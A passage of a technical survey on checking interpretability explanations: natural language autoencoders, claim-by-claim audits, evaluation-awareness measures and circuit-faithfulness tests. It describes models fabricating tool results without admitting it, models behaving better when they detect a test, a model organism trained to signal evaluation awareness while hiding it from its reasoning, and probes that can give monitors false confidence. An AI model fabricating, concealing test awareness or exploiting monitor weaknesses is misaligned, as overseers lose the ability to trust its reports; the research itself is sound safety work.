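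All these experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's open configuration. With the larger set, Anthropic's NLA for the same model reached an FVE of 0.75. The results may not carry over to larger models, whose explanations are more accurate. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the corresponding figures were 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about particular names and 24% for claims about details. Its explanations were more accurate than the smaller model's, but its FVE was lower, at 0.61. This comparison is rough because the subject models differ.

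### What more training improves and what it harms

Anyone with the original text can check claims about it, so NLAs would be more valuable if they revealed things that the text does not. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed tests for this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their basic NLA read one activation from layer 24 and trained for 500 steps of reinforcement learning. They trained each version three times with different random seeds.

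Their first group of tests concerns latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but does not report when asked. The researchers tested whether the explanations revealed a blog author's age group, the period when a prose passage was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen the same questions in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or the NLA's explanations of a few activations from that document. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations than with the document.

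This goes beyond Anthropic's tests, because the same reader did better with the explanations than with the text. But the advantage depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which left less for an NLA to add. The verbalizer may also have drawn some of the conclusions itself. It is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it can infer things the activation does not contain.

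Another test measures whether explanations reveal why the model made a mistake. Qwen is given 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. In some cases, Qwen chooses the marked answer but answers correctly when the square is absent, so the square misled it. In others, it gives the same wrong answer with or without the square. A judge model has to tell the two kinds of case apart using an explanation of the activation at the last square. The test set contains 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty.

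In the third test, which concerns fabrication, Qwen has to look up a fact, citation or status, but the tool it needs is broken. The researchers kept the tasks in which Qwen reliably invented an answer without admitting it, and checked whether the explanations described the answer as fake. The judge flagged about 1% of the explanations of transcripts without fabrication. The results varied too much between seeds to compare versions of the NLA.

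The researchers also ran simpler tests. In one, the subject models had learned to keep a secret word, and the researchers checked whether the explanation revealed it. In another, they added a concept to the activations by steering and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. In a third, Qwen answered problems from MATH, a mathematics dataset, without written working, and they checked whether the explanation named a plausible method.

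Averaged over four versions of the NLA and three seeds for each, performance on every test improved sharply during the first 100 steps. After that, the tests diverged:

| Test | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Secret word | Kept improving for most of training |
| Added concept | Kept improving for most of training |
| Misleading hint | No further improvement |
| Age of blog author | No further improvement |
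| Historical period | Declined |
| Method for MATH problems | Declined |

The reconstruction reward improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that where performance declined, the information was in the activations but contributed little to reconstruction, so more useful material replaced it in the limited space. Where performance stayed flat, the activations may contain little more to report. Predicting whether Qwen would have answered differently without the hint may require more information than one activation contains.

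The best point to stop training therefore depends on which untouched score is used. Stopping at 100 steps would suit the MATH test but lose much of the improvement on secret words. FVE rises either way, so researchers can't use it to choose. They have to decide which kinds of information they need and test for those.

### Changes to the recipe

Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer more input. A version given activations from 28 layers was better at detecting concepts added early in the network and about as good or better on the other tests. Adding a learned summary of activations at earlier tokens helped it identify a text's historical period but made little difference elsewhere.

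Another limitation is that an Anthropic NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to explain every token of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tried explaining the average of the activations over a stretch of text. Wider stretches helped to reveal fabrication until they extended past the invented passage. They also made it harder to find a secret word, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. Training on averages reduced the damage from averaging.

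Giving an NLA more input can also make copying easier. An NLA that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for the basic version. This NLA reached an FVE of about 0.8, but a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached 0.64, so much of a high FVE can come from repeating the end of the text. Bazzani and Mossing did not find that copying hurt performance on their tests, but an NLA that mostly quotes would give an auditor little information beyond what is in the transcript.

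Their most direct attempt to improve accuracy was to reward true claims. After the usual 500 steps, they trained for 50 more with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. The judge compared each explanation with the text so far and with four continuations sampled for it, and gave a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The new reward was

$$r'=r+\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction reward and $\beta$ here is a weight of 0.0213, chosen so that the judge's score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The explanations became less sensitive to added concepts, but there was no other clear loss. Opus also judged the accuracy test, so its consistent mistakes could have inflated the result, as Gemini's could in Goodfire's experiment.

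Using such supervision throughout training worked less well. False claims became rarer, but mainly because the text became vague and hedged. For a page introducing new indie and folk artists, the basic NLA described a "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC", while the one trained on accuracy throughout described a "music listing involving release or artist context". The second description is harder to refute but contains very little information. An explainer that can't get the details right can avoid the penalty by leaving them out. The 50-step version raised the judge's rating of vagueness only from 3.2 to 3.6, and its scoring instructions gave almost no credit for statements that were true but uninformative.

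Those instructions also told the judge to ignore claims it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state. Such claims did not affect the extra reward, whether they were true or false. The extra reward thus improved the claims that anyone could check against the text, but provided no direct training signal for claims about the model's inner state.

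## Checking a free-text explanation claim by claim

A reconstruction score covers a whole paragraph, so it doesn't show which sentences are true. An auditor can split the explanation into claims and compare each one with the input text. The auditor can then change each claim in turn, measure how much worse the reconstruction gets, and repeat the test with a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. Claims about what the subject model believes need a different kind of evidence, because the input text can't confirm or refute them.

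### Comparing claims with the input

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model each explanation and the text up to the point where the activation was recorded. The judge split the explanation into claims and labelled each one supported, contradicted or unsupported. One text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was right that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell.

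In explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were contradicted or unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, which can contain predictions about upcoming text. The explanations were also informative, since a model that read only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

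When Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's training method on three open models, the share of contradicted or unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a similar decline in accuracy during the MATS team's ordinary training run. For Anthropic's Claude NLAs, that share stayed roughly flat. The results may differ because the subject models and judges differed, but none of the results suggests that more training removes false claims.

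Given the pattern in the Opus 4.6 NLA's errors, an auditor can give more weight to claims about themes and to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured recurrence by generating explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often each claim made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. However, repetition is not independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer wrote every explanation and could make the same mistake at every token, such as swapping "Lyon" and "Marseille".

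### Changing one claim at a time

A false claim may be padding that the reconstructor ignores, or it may be something that the reconstructor relies on. Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* distinguishes the two by changing one claim and measuring the reconstruction again. The score is a normalised cosine similarity between the true activation $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

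The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from other texts, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. If $z$ is the explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same explanation with only claim $c$ changed, the fall in the score is

$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim is grounded if this fall exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05.

Dingeto worked through the method on stories generated from a template, where the truth is known. Each story has a random name, place, object, activity and ending. The activation comes from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, then juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer described Mia at a market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell. This explanation scored 0.94.

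| Claim | True? | Fall in score | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| Market | No | 0.10 | Yes |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| Paint | No | 0.14 | Yes |
| Shell | No | 0.00 | No |
| Forest (from the explanation of a retrained subject model) | Yes | 0.32 | Yes |

"Forest" is true, and the reconstruction depends on it. "Mia" is also true, but the score provides no evidence for it. "Shell" is invented, but including it doesn't lower the score, so training doesn't discourage it. "Market" and "mirror" are more troubling because they are false and the reconstructor needs them to rebuild the activation. The activation can't contain "paint", because the program chose the activity at random and the story hasn't reached it yet. Even so, changing "paint" lowered the score more than changing any other word in the explanation. A large fall in the score therefore shows that the reconstructor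 uses a word, not that the word is true.

Changing exactly one claim can be difficult. One language model did so in only 68% of its edits. Most of its other edits also rewrote nearby text, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. Dingeto used another model, which changed only the intended claim in 99% of its edits. Replacing the claim's words with neutral filler takes less work and gave nearly the same results.

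### How little one claim affects the score

Dingeto then audited 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's explanations had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of its score, whereas masking its content words left only 4%. The score therefore depends on the explanation's general meaning and hardly at all on any one detail.

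The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is present. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, reconstruction recovered it only 28% of the time. But low sensitivity probably explains only part of the result. Linear probes also recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general meaning, so many details may not be in the activation.

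The same weakness explains a result from Denamganaï's tests, in which the reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into an activation and the candidate closest to the true activation won. An activation's own explanation always beat explanations of other activations, but it beat copies of itself containing one false claim only 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%), which is compatible with guessing. Denamganaï uses "identification" for picking out the right activation and "discrimination" for telling a true account of it from a false one. Training requires only identification, because it never compares a true account of an activation with a false one.

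The geometry explains why one false claim is so hard to detect. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, when it was already about 22 degrees from the true activation. The movement was almost at right angles to the existing error, so the new error is roughly

$$\sqrt{22^2+1.6^2}\approx 22.06\ \text{degrees}$$

In one example, the edit made a claim false by changing "trademark" to "copyright". Edits like this increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

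This test favored the NLA because the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and could compare each candidate with the true activation, which a human reader can't do. Anyone with access to the conversation could also have caught the false claims by reading it. Denamganaï did not test claims about what the model plans or intends.

### Using an independent reconstructor

In all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on template stories, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to use. To expose them, Dingeto trained another reconstructor without showing it any of the pair's explanations, then repeated the edits. For the coded parts of the story, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not due to the new reconstructor being worse in general. Training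 the new reconstructor on descriptions with different sentence patterns gave nearly the same result.

Paraphrasing would not reliably expose such a code, just as it would miss the Lyon–Marseille swap. Denamganaï found that paraphrasing explanations with an outside model usually had little effect on a released NLA's reconstructions. The typical change was 2% of the distance between reconstructions from different conversations. This result is evidence only against codes that depend on the choice between synonyms.

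Dingeto used two training methods to reward the released NLA's verbalizer for grounded claims. Both raised the reward, but neither changed the grounded share in the separate claim-by-claim audit by more than the margin of error. The share was 2.1% before training, 2.5% after one method and 2.0% after the other. The verbalizers had merged and rearranged sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

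Choosing the most truthful of five explanations also helped little, because few explanations were mostly true. It reduced the share of false claims from 75% to 69%.

### Training the subject model to keep facts readable

Dingeto's proposed remedy changes the subject model instead of the NLA. During training, small linear classifiers read the subject model's activations and predict chosen facts, such as which words appeared recently. A program adds their loss to the usual loss for predicting text:

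$$L=L_{\text{text}}+w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

The weight $w$ controls how strongly training favours keeping these facts readable. On the template stories, the remedy raised the text-prediction loss by only 0.001 nats (natural-log units). New NLAs trained on the resulting model described the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Keeping 64 chosen words readable raised the model's loss by about 0.010 nats, which means it gave the correct next token about 1% less probability. This increase was too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, the increase was 0.14–0.20 nats, or about 13–18% less probability. With 64 words, 44% of the verbalizer's claims about recent words were true, compared with 6% without the remedy.

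A new linear probe was more reliable than the verbalizer's text. Dingeto tested it by replacing true words in explanations with false ones, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The penalty for these words was about 87% smaller than for random false words. The probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% in a model trained without the remedy.

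The developer has to choose the facts in advance, and the remedy doesn't protect any others. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, though using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. A readable fact may also have no effect on behaviour. Replacing the activation that contained the chosen facts hardly changed what the model did, so the remedy can show that a model stores a fact without showing that the model uses it.

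### Inventing fewer details

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use two models in their method, AVPO, described in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. The first tries to reconstruct the original text from an activation, and the second answers questions using only that reconstruction. An auditor can then see whether an error was already in the reconstruction. The team trained the first model on pairs of better and worse reconstructions, teaching it to prefer those that preserved the general meaning, the details, and the names and numbers.

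On 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes, AVPO invented a patient's name 10% of the time, compared with 87–99% for three methods that answer questions directly from activations. But it gave the correct name only 3% of the time, so it improved mainly by leaving names out. This seems to come more from the design than from the preference training, because the rate was already 6% before that training. Preference training improved the general meaning but reduced accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, which is no better than guessing without the text. The share of highly repetitive outputs in the main tests also rose, from under 1% to 28%.

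Lek and colleagues changed the NLA's reward instead. If activations and reconstructions have length 1, the lowest possible average loss for explanation $z$ is

$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that $z$ could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average is zero either way, so the explanation earns nothing. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation, and the verbalizer earns a reward if its explanation helps remove the noise. On three open models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. The reward still doesn't check claims against the text.

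### Claims about what the model believes

An auditor can check whether a text mentions Lyon, but not whether the model believes it is being tested. That belief matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The model's writing is a poor guide to whether it has recognised one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

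Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted the response as showing awareness if the explanation of any of these tokens referred to a test. Since they couldn't observe the model's belief, they checked whether this measure responded to three changes that should affect it:

- *Evaluations compared with real use.* The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. It was 4% on transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That was two transcripts of 50, both about designing evaluations.
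- *Steering.* Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- *More realistic prompts.* The team had Claude rewrite prompts from 11 evaluations, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

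Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this measure only for comparisons, because its percentages don't estimate how strongly the model believes anything and can be too high or too low. If explanations falsely mentioned a test at 0.1% of tokens, with each error independent of the others, about 5% of responses would count as aware. At 1% of tokens, about 39% would. The measure was too low on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. It showed less awareness than the model expressed in words, partly because the relevant passage usually fell outside the 50 tokens.

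Šekrst and Geld object that these experiments show only that some internal state varies between tests and ordinary use. That state could represent that the prompt sounds artificial or that it is formatted like a benchmark question. Making a prompt more realistic changes both, along with any belief about being tested. The steering result doesn't rule out these explanations either, because steering adds to the activations the same concept that the verbalizer is then expected to report.

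Research on probes shows that an apparent signal of evaluation awareness may instead reflect the prompt's format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Devbunova found that probes trained to separate benchmark questions from chat mainly detected their format. When the training examples varied format and context separately, the probes recovered a real signal of context. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a study of linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, warns that monitoring with such probes can create false confidence. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a direction built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced much of each published probe score. Tests of NLAs also need to vary format and context separately, using real users' questions written like exams and test questions written like ordinary chat.

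Donnelly and colleagues created a partial answer key for whether a model believes it is being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of answers normally and 94% when the model was told in the prompt that this was an evaluation. Linear probes and two other methods of reading activations could not reliably predict the sign. The team did not test NLAs. Exam-like cues also trigger the sign, which appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The answer key therefore doesn't fully separate the model's belief that it is being evaluated from its reaction to the format.

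Šekrst and Geld propose reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does. They also suggest treating the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones, though they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the two rates are similar. Their most useful proposal is to edit a claim about belief, for example to say that the model believes it is talking to a real user, and steer the subject model with the resulting change in the reconstruction. If the reconstruction hardly changes, the reconstruction score never supported the original claim. If it does change, researchers can test a prediction written down beforehand, such as that steering will make the model less cautious. If the state represented only exam formatting, steering would be more likely to change the layout of the answer.

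## Testing an account of a circuit by intervention

An account of a circuit names the components that carry out a task and describes what each one contributes. Researchers can't confirm it from the input text, just as they can't confirm claims about beliefs that way, so they change the named components, or all the others, and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. Passing this test is stronger evidence than a match between a label and some text. But someone who searches through enough circuits, directions or test designs can find a false account that passes.

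### One task and two kinds of intervention

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explains how GPT-2 small does this using a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass on the position of "John", which steers a group of heads called name movers away from that name. The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

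The team measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 on such prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

In activation patching, a program replaces one component's activation on a first prompt with the same component's activation on a second. The audit of OpenAI's neuron labels used this method with years. Suppose the right answer to the first prompt is "Mary", and the second prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to", so its right answer is "John". If replacing a head's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second changes the model's answer from "Mary" to "John", that head carries information the model uses to choose between the names.

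Ablation removes a component's information without putting in a particular answer. It can set the component's activation to zero, replace it with an average over many prompts, or replace it with the activation from a random prompt, which is called resampling. Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with the same sentence pattern but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name comes next but remove information about which names were in the prompt.

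### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the model's performance remains. If $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with everything ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model. Scores can be negative or above 1. The name is misleading, because the score depends only on outputs and doesn't test the account's claims about each component. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio that leaves out $m(\varnothing)$, and their circuit scored 87%.

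A circuit can score well and still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either one works. An account of just one of them gets full marks. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should still perform alike after losing the same components. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, this difference should be small:

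$$\left|\,m(C\setminus K)-m(M\setminus K)\,\right|$$

If $K$ is the whole circuit that the account describes, removing $K$ leaves nothing of that circuit, but the model still succeeds by using its other copy. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. Ablating all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their function.

A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. The circuit looked complete when the team removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but a search for the most damaging sets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, but even random removals showed that it was incomplete.

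The third criterion, minimality, requires every component in the circuit to matter. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal made this head's contribution visible. Every head passed, though some changed performance by only about 1% of the full logit difference.

### How one circuit can score 0.87 and 0.20

Suppose a circuit contains the heads that determine which of the two names the model predicts, but not the components that signal that a name comes next. A researcher tests the circuit with two kinds of ablation.

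| Invented example: logit difference | Average over prompts with other names | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Everything ablated | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Only the circuit intact | 3.48 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness | 0.87 | 0.20 |

The averages still contain the signal that a name comes next, because that signal is the same in every prompt, so the circuit receives it from outside and works almost normally. Zeros remove the signal, and the circuit's heads then have little effect. Both scores are correct. The 0.87 supports the claim that the circuit chooses the right name once the model is going to produce a name, while the 0.20 counts against the claim that the circuit performs the whole task.

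Averaging over prompts can also hide a circuit's failures on individual prompts. A circuit that scored 1.74 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest would average the same 0.87 without behaving like the model on any of them.

### How much these choices move published scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices in such a test:

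- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate components or the connections (edges) between them
- what to replace their activations with
- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain ones
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six choices about how to run the test. With just two options for each choice, a researcher could run up to 64 different tests and report only the one with the highest score.

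For the IOI circuit, ablating edges instead of components raised the score substantially, while using resampled activations instead of average ones, or ablating at every token, lowered it. The original score was 87%, but some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. The version that best matched the original account, which ablated edges at specific tokens, had a median score well over 100%. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts also gave much higher scores than dividing the circuit's average performance by the full model's. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

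The choice of ablation can change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only the positions of tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the edge looks unnecessary, but zeroing destroys it. An earlier study counted the edge as part of the true circuit but tested search algorithms that used resampling, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, and had all the algorithms work on edges, every algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

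### A fixed test for circuit-finding methods

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), takes most of these choices away from the people being tested by fixing the tasks, the metric and the prompt that supplies each replacement activation. It also has a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

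It scores methods for finding circuits instead of single circuits. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR gives higher, and therefore better, scores to circuits made of components that help with the task. CMD measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, so 0 is best and a circuit that outperforms the model loses points. Using both metrics separates the aim of finding helpful components from the aim of matching the full model, which earlier studies had often mixed.

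On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, and circuits found by the best methods had about 0.02 or 0.03. Edge patching, which measures the effect of each edge by patching it alone, had the lowest CMD. But when Mueller and colleagues tried the methods on a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, edge patching ranked the true edges worse than random scores did. It scored 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for the best method, where 1 is perfect. Edge patching is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, which may explain part of this. Patching edges one at a time can also miss their combined effects. A method that finds circuits with the right output in one model may therefore fail to find the true edges in another.

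The benchmark also gives little weight to very small circuits, which are the easiest to understand. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges cover a twentieth of the range, so they would add only about 0.05 to CMD even if they all scored zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits with 5% of the edges. With one discovery method on GPT-2, a circuit found on ordinary two-person IOI prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three people. A circuit found on the three-person prompts scored −0.85 on those same prompts. The highest score across all variants of the task was 0.42. Other methods may do better, but a circuit found on one sentence pattern needs to be tested on others.

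*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark.

### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score shows whether a set of components is enough to produce the output, but not whether an account correctly describes what each component does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests the description as well. If a head carries only one piece of information, replacing its activation with one from any other prompt that shares that information should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. An account therefore implies a list of swaps that should have no effect on behaviour.

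Suppose the account says that certain heads pass on only whether the repeated name came first or second, that the name movers use this to copy the other name, and that the remaining heads don't matter. The test then runs as follows:

1. The researcher writes the account as a diagram that links each component to the quantity it supposedly computes.
2. A program picks a test prompt, such as the one about Mary and John, in which the repeated name came second.
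3. For the heads that supposedly carry this position, it picks a random prompt with the same value, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom threw a ball to", and uses their activations from there.
4. For the heads that supposedly don't matter, it uses activations from random prompts of any kind.
5. It works backwards from the output and gives each route through the model its own replacements, so that information can't reach the output by a route that the account leaves out.
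6. It repeats this for many prompts and measures the average loss, which is the model's prediction error.

One way to report the result is as the share of the model's performance that survives the swaps:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{swapped}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the outputs come from unrelated prompts. If the heads in step 3 also carry the name itself, "Tom" will interfere with the choice between "Mary" and "John", the loss will rise, and the account will fail. Redwood Research used the method to refine its explanations of a small language model that continues repeated patterns and of a model that checks whether brackets are balanced. The method is hard to apply to large models because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

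Some false or empty accounts still pass. For example, the account "the whole model computes the answer" permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the loss. A score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how specific the account is.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose an account wrongly dismisses two heads, one that adds 1 to the logit difference and one that subtracts 1. Replacing both heads' activations with activations from random prompts removes both effects, so the total hardly changes and the account passes. This could happen in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the logit of the correct name. Replacing the activations of one dismissed head at a time would expose the error, because the logit difference would change by 1.

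The test also can't distinguish between two accounts that permit the same swaps. In a sentence with two names, it can't tell a head that carries the position of the repeated name from one that carries the position of the other name, because each position determines the other. Prompts with three names would distinguish the two accounts.

### Directions that work through an unused path

Researchers often want to know which direction inside a component carries a piece of information. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $a$ and $a'$ are a component's activations on two prompts, patching along $v$ replaces $a$ with

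$$a+\left(v\cdot a'-v\cdot a\right)v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $v$ until such patches change the output as intended, so it optimises the test score directly.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units, with activations $h=(x,0,x)$ and

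$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3$$

Unit 1 tracks the input but isn't connected to the output. Unit 2 is connected but always zero, so all the information goes through unit 3. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden activations change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$, exactly what an input of 5 gives. The patch uses the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the inactive one, which makes $v$ appear to carry the input when it doesn't.

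The team found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in a block of neurons between the name movers and the heads that send the position signal. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, though patching the entire block slightly increased that preference. Three quarters of the dimensions in this block can't affect the output. Removing the part of the direction in those dimensions reduced the effect to 13.5%. The team ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, which suggests that this direction does carry the position.

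In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They applied the check to unit 3 in the small network, the unit that really carries the signal, and found that only 20% of its effect remained. But they used the connected part of the direction at its reduced length, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. Once rescaled, the connected part transfers the whole effect, and so does the connected part of the misleading direction. This example doesn't settle whether the check works in GPT-2, because the check can't distinguish the two directions in a network with one output.

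Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the suspicious direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to an answer, so a component is important if patching it removes half the preference, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment on factual knowledge, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and did not test it on others.

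The two teams agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Both found the position signal in the residual stream after the same layer, and neither found much sign of it in the block of neurons. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses it. It is a warning sign if patching the direction works but patching the whole component does nothing.

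### Matching any algorithm to any network

An account can also be a short algorithm with named variables. To test it, researchers need a map from each variable to the part of the activations that corresponds to it. They set a variable in the algorithm to its value on another input, and set the corresponding activations in the network to their values on that same input. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs then agree. The theory behind the test is called causal abstraction, and Geiger (2025) uses it to describe activation patching, causal scrubbing and DAS in the same terms.

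Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it perfectly:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
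- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because such a map can act like a very large lookup table. Each input produces a unique activation, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables and select an activation that produces the required output. The map therefore does the computation that the account attributes to the network. The proof's assumptions are mostly realistic, though a network with a very large vocabulary may be unable to produce some outputs.

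The team also trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family, using an algorithm for IOI with one variable for the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, accuracy was nearly perfect even for models with random weights. For the model with 410 million parameters, accuracy was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. This resembles the good scores of SAE features from random networks, except that here the evidence comes from interventions.

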